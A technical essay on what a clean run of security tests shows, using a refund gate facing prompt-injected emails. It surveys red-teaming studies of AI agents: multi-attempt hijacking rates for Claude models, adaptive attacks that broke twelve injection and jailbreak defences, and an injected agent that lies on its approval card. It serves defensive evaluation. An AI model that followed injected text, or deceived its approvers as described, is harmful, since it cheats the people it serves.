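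For the gate, even 80 may be too high. None of the attack scenarios had a valid approval record, so the gate refused every forbidden configuration change for the same basic reason. In a separate test that varied the record itself, the gate refused all 90 requests whose records had a wrong or missing field and allowed all ten with valid records. These 90 cases test the gate's rules more directly than another 90 persuasive tickets would. Shayoni and colleagues restrict their claim to deployments where attackers cannot alter the records.

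### Fifty payloads with 200 trials each

The refund suite's 10,000 trials are only partly independent. Each of its 50 payloads appears in 200 trials, with different encodings and base requests. If a claim that the limit was raised fails to influence the gate in plain text, it will probably fail in most other encodings too.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They measure how similar results within a group are by the correlation r between two of them. Here, r = 0 means that the result of one trial gives no information about another with the same payload, and r = 1 means that all 200 trials of a payload have the same result.

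To see what r does, score each trial 1 for a decision change and 0 otherwise. The variance of one score is p(1 − p). The total for a payload with m trials has m such variances, plus m(m − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to r × p(1 − p). Its variance is therefore

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Independent trials would give m × p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate p equally well.

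With r = 0.1, the design effect for the refund suite is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 10,000 trials provide about as much information as 478 independent trials.

| r | Effective sample size | Exact one-sided limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| 0.01 | 3,344 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 478 | 0.62% | 0.63% |
| 0.3 | 165 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The rows between 0 and 1 are approximations, since the design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate and not the chance of seeing zero. They still show that even a correlation of 0.1 raises the limit about twentyfold.

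Real attack suites can be well above that. Besides their scripted trials, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected task from AgentDojo, the simulated office used earlier to test an agent runtime. These combinations included only 26 different injected tasks. When the agent wrote the approval card itself and lied about what it was doing, the attack succeeded in 54% of the combinations, with an interval of 42–65% calculated by resampling whole injected tasks.

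Treating the 609 results as independent would give an interval of about 50–58%. The published interval is nearly three times as wide, which implies a design effect of about 8 and an effective sample size of about 70. With an average of 23 combinations per injected task, r is roughly 0.3. This estimate relies on rounded figures and unequal groups, and r could differ a lot in another suite. If r were similar for the refund payloads, the limit would be about 2%.

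### Why a clean suite cannot measure r

The tester cannot calculate r from the 10,000 results, because r depends on whether failures cluster within payloads, and there are no failures. The usual formula gives zero divided by zero.

Suppose two gates each change the decision in 0.5% of trials in the long run. In gate A, the failures are scattered at random, so the chance of no failure in 10,000 trials is 0.995^10,000, or about 2 in 10²². In gate B, each new payload has a 0.5% chance of working, and if it works, it does so in all 200 of its trials. The chance that none of the 50 payloads works is 0.995^50, or 78%. A suite with no failures therefore practically rules out gate A, but it is the likely result for gate B.

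Resampling does not help either. Any sample drawn from 10,000 zeros is all zeros, so the method Kodathala and colleagues used would give an interval from 0% to 0%.

An estimate of r has to come from somewhere else, such as the deliberately broken gates of the previous section or an older version of the gate that failed, but different faults fail on different inputs. For example, a gate that reads the refund limit from the email fails on every payload that claims a new limit, in every encoding it can read. A gate that crashes on a rare character might fail in only one encoding, whatever the payload.

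The second kind of fault also shows that grouping trials by payload may be wrong. If the result depended only on the encoding, there would be 20 independent units and the limit would be 14%; if it depended only on the base request, there would be ten and the limit would be 26%. The 5.8% limit is therefore the worst case only for similarity among trials that share a payload.

A tester who cannot estimate r can report the limit for r = 1 and try to lower it by adding payloads. A suite with 500 payloads, two encodings and ten base requests also has 10,000 trials, but its limit at r = 1 is 0.6%. This limit is valid only if the 500 payloads are independent of one another, and 500 rewordings of the finance notice would not be.

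### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics represents the tester's belief about p as a probability distribution and updates it after the trials. The starting belief, or prior, is often a beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior carries about as much information as having already seen a failures and b clean trials. After n more clean trials, the updated distribution is Beta(a, b + n).

Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean trials, there is a 95% probability that p lies below about 3/(n + 1), which is almost the same as the bound from the rule of three. Unlike the rule of three, this is a direct statement about p. With this prior, the probability that the next n trials will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). So after 10,000 clean trials, the chance of another 10,000 clean trials is only about one half.

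The agreement with the rule of three depends on that prior. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing, gives an upper limit of about 1.9/n, or 0.019% for the refund suite. Winkler and colleagues show that reducing a and b further can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that these priors are not really uninformative when there are no failures, and recommend a prior based on what is known. In the dye example, if doctors expect the new product to carry about the same risk as the old one and are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%, their upper limit after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

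For a security gate, the prior must also specify how often a faulty gate fails. Suppose the tester thinks there is an even chance that the gate is sound, meaning that p is exactly zero, and treats the 10,000 trials as independent.

- If a faulty gate could have any value of p with equal probability, a clean suite has a chance of only 1 in 10,001 of coming from a faulty gate. The probability that the gate is sound rises from 50% to 99.99%.
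- If a faulty gate fails on one input in 100,000, it passes the suite 90% of the time. The probability that the gate is sound rises from 50% to about 52%.

The data are the same in both cases. Nearly all of the difference comes from what the tester assumed about faults before running any trials, and subtle faults are the ones that survive code review and ordinary testing. A report that gives a probability of soundness should therefore state the prior and show how the probability changes under other priors.

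An upper limit is also a poor substitute for p in later calculations. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's limit as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using their best estimate of the rate put it at 5.3%. Overestimating the false-positive rate is cautious when judging the test, but it understates the chance that a positive result is real. A security team would make the same mistake if it tested an attack detector on 10,000 harmless emails, saw no false alarm, and used 0.03% as the false-alarm rate when deciding how seriously to take the first alert.

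Adding limits together causes another distortion, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounded pessimism. Suppose two components each pass 10,000 independent trials. Each has a limit of 0.03%, so adding the limits gives 0.06% for the sum of their failure rates. But if each failed at 0.03%, the chance of both passing every trial would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Applying the 5% standard to both sets of trials together gives a limit of 0.03% for the sum.

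### How low a rate can testing show?

Under the rule of three, it takes about 3/p independent trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below p. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, worked out what this means for software that controls aircraft. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single failure would take an average of ten billion hours to appear, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average would be 114 years.

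Butler and Finelli also considered whether finding and fixing bugs could provide a shortcut. Reliability growth models use the rate at which bugs have appeared so far to predict the failure rate after the next repair. In one published experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the number of bugs removed rose from one to six. Extending that trend, they calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the model predicted the required rate. Even if the trend continued, finding the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

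In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise calls the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by testing, and cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on the same problem.

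Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. In their example, if a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure drops to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it drops to 16 days. They set such systems aside because their paper is about real-time systems, and systems this slow do not usually count as real-time.

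A refund gate may well qualify. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day and wants to show that it should expect no more than one decision change in ten years, or one in 3.65 million requests. This requires about 11 million trials without a decision change. They take three hours at a thousandth of a second each, or about four months if the gate calls a language model and each trial takes a second.

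For a gate made of ordinary comparisons, the obstacle is finding enough suitable emails, not computing time. The tester would need 11 million emails that are independent of each other and represent the shop's future mail, but the existing suite has 1,000 distinct emails built from 50 ideas. If the mail changes after the test, for example because a new group of fraudsters starts writing to the shop, the limit no longer applies.

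### The chance that the next input shows something new

The rule of three uses only the number of failures. A fuzzing campaign also records what the program did on each input, and Böhme's *STADS* (2018) uses that record to estimate how much the campaign has yet to find. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers who have caught a few hundred insects estimate how many species they have missed. In testing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species corresponds to a behaviour the tester can observe, such as the path the program takes through its code.

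Suppose a fuzzer generates a million emails for the refund gate. The tester records the route that each one takes, and 40 of the routes occur exactly once. Now choose any one of the million emails and imagine that it had arrived last. It would have shown a new route only if no other email had taken the same one, which is true of 40 emails. So the chance that the next email shows a new route is about

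40/1,000,000 = 0.004%.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the Enigma code in the Second World War. If the tester counts a decision change as its own species, the first decision change would be a new species, so its probability cannot exceed the true probability of seeing a new species. In this sense, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as a limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error when none has appeared so far.

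For the refund gate, the rule of three gives a lower figure, 3/1,000,000 or 0.0003%, because it leaves out harmless new routes. The Good–Turing figure of 0.004% is more useful for deciding whether to continue. It means the tester can expect a new route about once in every 25,000 emails, so the campaign is still reaching untested code. If no route had occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, but there could still be routes left to find. The estimate is a best estimate with no 95% margin built in.

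The calculation assumes that the fuzzer draws each input independently from a fixed distribution. A mutation fuzzer that builds on inputs that reached new code changes its distribution as it runs. The estimate also excludes inputs that the fuzzer cannot generate, even if the gate would mishandle them.

The tester ran all 10,000 trials in the refund suite, so there is no next input to predict. To use the rule of three or the Good–Turing estimate as intended, the tester would have to write down how to produce new emails, draw them at random, and claim a limit only for emails produced that way.

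## What does zero show about an attacker who adapts?

If 10,000 independent trials produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.03%, but that rate is an average over the inputs that the tester drew. An attacker needs only one email that works and can choose where to look for it. Suppose a bug makes the refund gate allow any refund if the email contains one particular 12-character string. Random emails almost never contain that string, so the average failure rate is practically zero, and no feasible number of random trials would expose the bug. An attacker who has read the code would still succeed on the first attempt.

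### An attacker with as many attempts as the tester

Even an attacker who only guesses can do well against a gate that passed. The tester's upper limit is the failure rate p at which n clean trials would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. If the true rate is at that limit, an attacker who draws n inputs independently from the same population also has a 5% chance of failing every time. The chance of at least one success is therefore

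1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.05 = 95%.

This holds for any n. A clean suite of 100 trials does not rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker with 100 attempts, and neither does a clean suite of a million trials for an attacker with a million attempts. The true rate may be lower, or zero.

After n clean trials, the chance that an attacker with k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(k/n) at the limit. For n = 10,000, this chance grows with k as follows.

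| Attacker's attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 0.6% |
| 171 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 2,314 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success at or below 5%, the tester needs about 58.4 clean trials for every attempt the attacker can make, or 584,000 trials against an attacker with 10,000 attempts. If the refund suite counts as only 50 independent payloads, the limit allows a chance of success as high as 95% for an attacker with 50 new ideas.

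A shop can reduce k by closing an account after, say, 20 refused refunds. That helps less if the attacker can open more accounts, or practise on a copy of the gate's software and send the shop only the email that worked.

### Success rates by number of attempts

When a language model makes the decision, sending the same email again counts as a new attempt, because the model may answer differently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this effect on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports an average success rate of 57% for five injected tasks, such as running a malicious script or emailing a stolen login code. The average rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each task.

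Later tests of Anthropic's models show the same rise. The last column below gives the expected rate if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Target | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% in 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
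| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, which come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the last two rows come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the models.

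Every measured rate is below what independent attempts would produce, probably because the average mixes easy and hard cases. If attacks succeeded 71% of the time on four of CAISI's five tasks and never on the fifth, the average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. Repeating a hard case gains the attacker little, whereas moving to an easier one can gain a lot. Opus 4.6 is another example, since VentureBeat reports no success in 200 attempts when the same model worked in a restricted coding environment.

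Few developers publish attack success rates by number of attempts. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic did, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google and Meta gave no multi-attempt results.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on an Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the upper limit on the success rate would be 2.3%. The zero appears to depend on safeguards outside the model, because Anthropic gives a success rate of 3.70% without them. It gives 31.5% for the older Opus 4.8. These two figures make the zero more informative because they show that the attacks could work on a weaker target.

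### Why a directed search needs fewer attempts

The calculation for equal budgets assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failure. Suppose an attack on the refund gate needs five features in the email, and the attacker has ten options for each, only one of which works. Guessing all five at once takes 100,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can see how many of the five are right, changing one feature at a time takes at most 50 attempts.

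How much an attacker learns depends on what the system reveals. The attacker learns little from a reply of "refused" and more from a reply that identifies which rule the refund broke. If a detector returns a score between 0 and 1, the attacker can see whether each change helped. An attacker who knows the code may not need to search at all, as with the 12-character string.

An attacker can also make many more attempts than a typical test suite does. One standard method for attacking language models makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a single short piece of text.

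### Twelve defences and their second test

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and uses the results of earlier inputs to choose the next one. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero success rates for the attacker, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search that took no account of the defence.

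The new attacks all followed the same loop: propose some inputs, score the results, keep the best and use them to propose more. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- **Gradients:** calculate from the model's internal values which changes to the text are likely to help.
- **Reinforcement learning:** train a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
- **Evolutionary search:** have a language model vary the most successful attacks so far.
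- **People:** hold an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
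| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, the simulated office used in several earlier experiments. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had rates as low as 1% against AgentDojo's stored attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited the scoring rule.

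The evolutionary search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases with no information about how MELON works, and in 95% when it had the paper and the code. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors between them succeeded in all of them. Someone who runs only an automated search can therefore report zero successful attacks where a determined person would have succeeded.

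These rates do not carry over directly to the refund gate. In all 12 defences, a language model or a trained classifier reads the attacker's text, and its response determines the result. A gate made of ordinary comparisons gives the attacker's search much less to exploit, although a summarizing step that fills in "manager approved" would bring back the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much each attack needed, so their experiment shows that the defences can fail but not how expensive an attack would be for a criminal.

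CAISI's evaluation found a similar gap with less effort. The strongest existing attack hijacked the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace. On the remaining tasks, the best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. Testing on separate tasks matters because an attack could otherwise succeed only because of quirks in the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the three other environments.

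### Replaying old attacks, or searching again

A tester can replay a stored list of attacks against a new defence or restart the search for attacks with the defence in place. *Same Facts, Different Decision*, the study of a gate that decides again without the untrusted comments, used both methods on the same set of defences.

*Same Facts, Different Decision* tested Jev, a model that answers only with a probability, an option or a score. The paper searched for outside comments that add no facts to a case but still lead Jev to a wrong decision. Without a defence, the search succeeded on 75 of the 216 cases that Jev had decided correctly, taking an average of 14 queries per success. The paper then replayed those 75 successes against each defence and, in a second test, reran the search on about 60 cases.

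| Defence | Stored attacks blocked | Successes when the search is rerun, without → with the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to disregard the comments | 55% | 20 → 14 | 30% |
| Markers around the comments | 57% | 20 → 14 | 30% |
| Markers between the words | 49% | 21 → 16 | 24% |
| Task repeated after the comments | 41% | 21 → 13 | 38% |
| Human review of uncertain answers | 64% | 21 → 13 | 38% |
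| Filter for comments that reinterpret the question | 65% | 21 → 8 | 62% |
| Decision without the comments | 100% | not run | – |

Replaying stored attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is. The search that found them stopped at the first comments that worked on the undefended model, so those comments are fitted to that model's exact behaviour. Almost any change to the prompt will make some of them fail, even a change that makes the model no safer. A new search fits its comments to the changed prompt instead.

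For four of the six defences that the search attacked, the reduction was at most slightly more than half the replay figure. For the other two, the repeated task and the filter, the figures were nearly equal. Three identical searches without any defence succeeded 21, 24 and 22 times, so the samples are too small to rank defences that differ by two or three successes. In six of the eight successes against the filter, the search had switched to a kind of argument that the filter doesn't check for.

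The last row has no rerun because that gate's decision cannot depend on the comments, whatever the search tries.

The result also depends on which language model is used for the search. When a stronger model wrote the comments, the share of cases with a confirmed success rose from 34% to 58%. A zero obtained with one model may not hold against a newer one.

The origin of stored attacks also matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. So if a tester collects attacks on a weak model and replays them on a strong one, a low success rate is expected and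 reveals little about the strong model.

The figures for Opus 5 have the same limit. TechFeed reports that the 15-attempt benchmark draws on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and that it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. Such a benchmark measures resistance to the attacks it contains, not to those someone could find by working only on Opus 5 for a month.

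### Zero in 72, three times

A result of zero sometimes covers only part of an experiment. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies agents that choose software packages for a programmer. In the attack, a publisher adds a false claim about a competing package to the description of its own package, and the agent picks the wrong one. The paper proposes a check that flags any description that makes a claim about a competitor, true or false. To defeat the check, an attacker has to get a description past it that still changes the agent's choice.

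Louck and colleagues applied three fixed rewordings of the claim to each of 72 attacks, and none of the 216 reworded attacks met both conditions. Two of the rewordings never got past the check. The third got past it three times, always with the same pair of packages, but did not change the agent's choice. All 72 original attacks had succeeded on this agent without the check, so weak attacks do not explain the zero.

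Each reworded attack had only one attempt, though, and nobody revised it after it failed. The 72 attacks came from 24 pairs of packages, with three rewordings of each. If the pairs are the independent units, the upper limit on the success rate of one rewording is 12%. The result gives no limit for a fourth, untried rewording.

An informed attacker did slightly better in a separate experiment. The attacker was a language model that had information about how the check worked, about a second check that looked for suspicious wording, and about which claims both checks could miss. It wrote 30 templates for false claims, and 27 of them passed both checks every time. Louck and colleagues then used 29 of the templates in 348 decisions by another agent, and six decisions (1.7%) changed. The remaining template had passed both checks but never reached the agent, so its effect is unknown.

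At a rate of 1.7%, an attacker who made about 40 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Each of the six changed decisions came from a different template, so about one template in five worked at least once. An attacker who can publish many descriptions may care more about that one-in-five figure than about the 1.7% average.

A limitation of the search probably kept the rate down. As described, the attacker revised its templates based on the verdicts of the two checks, and only the finished templates went to the agent, so the attacker could learn to avoid detection but not to stay persuasive while doing so. Louck and colleagues observe that the templates that escaped detection were mostly too vague to influence the agent, though they restrict that conclusion to the templates in their search. A search that also used the agent's choices as feedback would be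 a harder test. The same language model wrote the templates and ran the main check, so using a different attacker would also make the test harder.

### What a long clean record adds

Some widely used programs have run under fuzzers for years, far longer than any of these experiments. Such a record is real evidence, but each further month adds less.

Suppose a program has one fault that affects one random input in 1,000, another that affects one in 10,000, a third that affects one in 100,000, and so on. A fuzzer needs about 1,000 tests to find the first, 10,000 to find the second and 100,000 to find the third, so doubling the number of tests finds only about 0.3 more faults on average. A year without a new fault might mean that none remain, or that the next one would take ten years to find.

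Real faults do not follow such a neat pattern, but the experiment behind Butler and Finelli's projection shows a similar trend. The next failure took about one input to appear after the first repair and about 1,250 inputs after the sixth.

A long record of clean tests offers protection against an attacker who uses the same fuzzer, because that attacker faces the same rising effort to find a fault, but not against one who uses a different method. In tests by Hriţcu and colleagues, the simplest generator ran about seven million programs without exposing one of the planted faults, and a better generator exposed it in about 13. The seven million clean tests were strong evidence of what the first generator would find, but almost no evidence of what the second would. Years of clean results from random input are also little evidence of what an attacker could find by reading the source code and working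 out which input would break it.

### When a failed search is informative

Nasr and colleagues say that no experiment can prove a defence robust. An evaluation can only try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail. A negative result is still useful, even though a cleverer attacker could always exist, because it puts a limit on what a certain kind of attacker can be expected to do. This holds as long as the tester states how many attempts the search had, what information it had, and whether it succeeded against a weaker target.

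The refund tester could run 20 separate searches against the real gate, each with 5,000 attempts, full access to the source code and a language model to write the emails. The tester could then run the same searches against the two broken gates that the original suite failed to flag. Suppose 18 of the 20 searches expose the timeout fault, 15 expose the swapped customer record, and none changes a decision on the real gate.

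The searches found faults in the broken gates that the 10,000 fixed trials had missed. The zero on the real gate is therefore evidence against faults that are about as hard to find, although the gate could still have a harder one. If the searches had also failed on the broken gates, the zero would show only that the method was weak.

Each attempt within a search depends on the ones before it, so the 20 searches count as 20 independent trials, provided each one starts afresh. Since all 20 failed, the upper limit on the chance that another search of the same kind would succeed is 14%. This limit applies to an attacker who adapts. Applying the rule of three to the 100,000 attempts in those searches would give 0.003%, but the rule requires independent attempts. To bring the limit below 5%, the tester would need a total of 59 searches without a success.

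The limit applies only to searches with the same budget, information and language model. An attacker with 50,000 attempts might succeed where every search of 5,000 failed. It therefore helps to report how many attempts each successful search on the broken gates took. If most searches exposed the timeout fault within 500 attempts, the budget of 5,000 was generous for faults of that kind, but if most needed 4,500, a somewhat harder fault would probably have been missed.

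## What do trials add to a guarantee by design, and what do both leave out?

Even if a tester's 59 searches all fail, an attacker with a larger budget might succeed. A gate that never receives the email withstands even that attacker, because an email cannot change the output of code that does not read it. This guarantee applies to the running shop only if the shop follows the design, which trials can check. Testers have found faults this way even in software with machine-checked proofs. Both methods miss some harm, because an email can cost the shop money without changing any of the gate's decisions.

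### A gate that never receives the email

Suppose a programmer writes the refund gate as a function g of four values: the customer, the order, the proposed amount and the limit. Together these make up the trusted part of the request, s. For any two emails u and u′, the decision is then

D(s, u) = g(s) = D(s, u′).

That line is the whole proof, which covers emails of every length and holds even if the attacker has read the code. A programmer can also add the property to an existing gate, as in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, where the gate decides again without the untrusted comments.

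The proof makes three assumptions about the shop:

- The function g uses only its four inputs. It reads no file, database or clock, and no variable that other code can change.
- The email does not affect the customer record or the limit. It may affect the proposed amount, which the equation holds fixed.
- The payment service carries out the gate's decision, whatever the email says.

The second assumption is easy to get wrong. Let r be the code that builds the request record from trusted data t and the email u, so that the shop's decision is g(r(t, u)). If r copies a "limit" field from the email, the email can affect the decision even though g never reads it directly.

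### Where the code can depart from the design

Ordinary programming can break each of these assumptions without anyone touching g.

| Departure | How the email gets back in | A trial that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state | A spam filter marks the sender as suspicious in the customer database, and the gate looks up that mark | Send the email, let the filter finish, then submit the refund |
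| Parsing before the gate | The shop takes the order number from the subject line, and the sender writes two numbers | Compare the loaded record as well as the decision |
| Logging | The gate writes a log entry before it answers, and the log rejects a character copied from the email | Put rare and invalid characters in the email |
| Error handling | A huge attachment exhausts the server's memory, and the calling code treats the missing answer as approval | Send very large emails |
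| Later edits | A programmer adds the customer's message to the record for staff to see, and a colleague later writes a rule that uses it | Rerun the suite after every change |

Once the gate cannot read the email, persuasive payloads add little to these trials, while unusual lengths, characters and timings add more. Ghosh's fuzzing of Tracekit Box was this kind of test.

The suite runs quickly when the gate is made of ordinary comparisons. If each trial takes a thousandth of a second, 10,000 trials take ten seconds, so a programmer can repeat them after every edit. With a proof on paper, someone has to recheck the proof when the code changes.

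### BioFirewall's red team

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe their trials as a check of this kind. The BioFirewall system screens plans for editing human genomes, including plans that AI agents draw up, and allows them, flags them for review or refuses them. It removes each plan's natural-language description before its rules run, so the verdict should depend only on structured fields, such as the type of edit and its location in the genome. Ali and colleagues therefore expected "by construction" that rewriting the description would not change a verdict.

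Ali and colleagues' red team tried to change BioFirewall's verdicts with injected instructions. It ran the same attack on two language models acting as judges, with six trials in each of two injection channels. Both models switched from refusing or flagging a plan to allowing it in 8 of 12 trials, while BioFirewall never switched. Ali and colleagues take BioFirewall's result as evidence that the implementation matches the design, but say it does not establish end-to-end security.

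The language models serve as a positive control because they show that the injected text could influence a system that read it. So few trials give only a rough idea of how often it would. For a channel with three successes in six trials, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%.

The paper also gives a reason to test guarantees by design. Ali and colleagues found and fixed two paths through which a plan's phrasing could lead to a wrong refusal. A screen that ignores phrasing should have no such paths, so either the code had departed from the design or the phrasing had reached the screen through an earlier step. Their main test of legitimate plans produced no refusals across 288 plans, but it used fixed wording and so could not have exposed either path.

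Trials and a guarantee by design both leave out four parts of the system: the step that turns a request into a structured plan, the code that fills in the plan's fields, the operator's settings, and whatever happens after approval. In the refund shop, the corresponding parts are the summarizing step, the record builder, the refund limits and the payment service.

### What each kind of check establishes

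Static information-flow analysis examines code without running it. The programmer marks the email as untrusted, and the tool follows that mark through every assignment and condition. If the code sets a variable when the email contains "chargeback" and later refuses the refund because of that variable, the tool reports a path from the email to the decision. A clean result from a sound tool covers every email, but only for the code it analysed. If the email goes into a database and comes back through a query that the tool does not follow, the tool loses the mark. These tools also raise false alarms. Most would report harmless code that adds the email's length to the limit and then subtracts it again.

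Bounded enumeration checks every case up to a certain size. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) applies it to a system in which ordinary code, not the language model, chooses the operation and authorizes actions. Each input gets a trust level from the channel it arrives on: the operator, the user, retrieved documents or the web. A value built from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations of inputs and found none in which a less trusted source changed the operation or authorized an action.

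Enumeration alone would give no guarantee for larger configurations. Shkolnikov extends the guarantee to them by noting that adding an input can never raise the combined trust level. A long chain of inputs therefore cannot gain authority that a short one lacks. The result still assumes that the software assigns each input to the right channel.

In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof assistant verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, and it removes the risk that a reader overlooks a gap. But it applies to the system as described to the proof assistant, so someone still has to judge whether that description fits the real system and whether the theorem is the one that matters.

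Differential testing runs the same inputs through two programs that should agree and reports any difference. It covers only the inputs that the tester ran, but it uses the real code, and the second program supplies the expected answer. *CAGE* uses it to compare the code of its exact checker with the formula that the paper proves correct. The test ran 200,000 cases (200 policies on 1,000 records each) against Open Policy Agent, a policy engine that other developers wrote. Differential testing misses any mistake that both programs share, so the independence of the second program matters.

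### Cedar: a proved model and a production engine

Amazon's Cedar is a language for authorization rules, with an engine that decides whether a given user may perform a given action. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a process that combines proof with testing:

1. Write a simple, runnable model of Cedar in a language designed for proofs.
2. Prove properties of the model. For example, the engine denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it.
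3. Write the production engine separately, in the programming language Rust.
4. Generate random policies and requests, run them through the model and the engine, and compare the answers.
5. Use property-based tests for the parts of the engine that the model leaves out.

While working on the proofs, the team found and fixed four bugs in the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. Random tests helped find another 21 bugs in various parts of Cedar. The two methods covered different code, so these counts don't show which is more effective. A proof about the model cannot expose a bug that exists only in the Rust code, but writing one means dealing with every case, including those that a random generator would rarely produce.

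The refund shop could copy this process on a small scale. A programmer would write the refund rules a second time, as a short model with no access to emails, and run both versions on the same requests. This would also catch some faults that the relative test misses, such as a NaN amount that the production gate allows and the model rejects.

### CompCert: where the tests found faults

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers used a proof assistant to show that most of its translation steps preserve the program's meaning.

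In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids constructs whose result the language standard leaves open, so a program should give the same output whichever correct compiler is used. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

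They found six mistranslations in CompCert's front end, the part that first processes the source code. The proof did not yet cover this part. One mistranslation involved the test −1 ≤ (1 && x), which is always true because the expression in brackets is always 0 or 1. CompCert's output made the test false by treating −1 as a very large positive number.

Two more bugs came from the formal description of the processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold a number below −32,768. The description left out that limit, so the proof was valid for a processor that differed from the real one. The assembler, another program in the toolchain, caught the mistake.

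Csmith found no mistranslations in the optimizing steps that the proof covered, although it had found them in that part of every other compiler it tested. The front-end bugs partly prompted CompCert's main developer to extend the proof to some of the conversions that had gone wrong. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no mistranslations anywhere in CompCert's development version.

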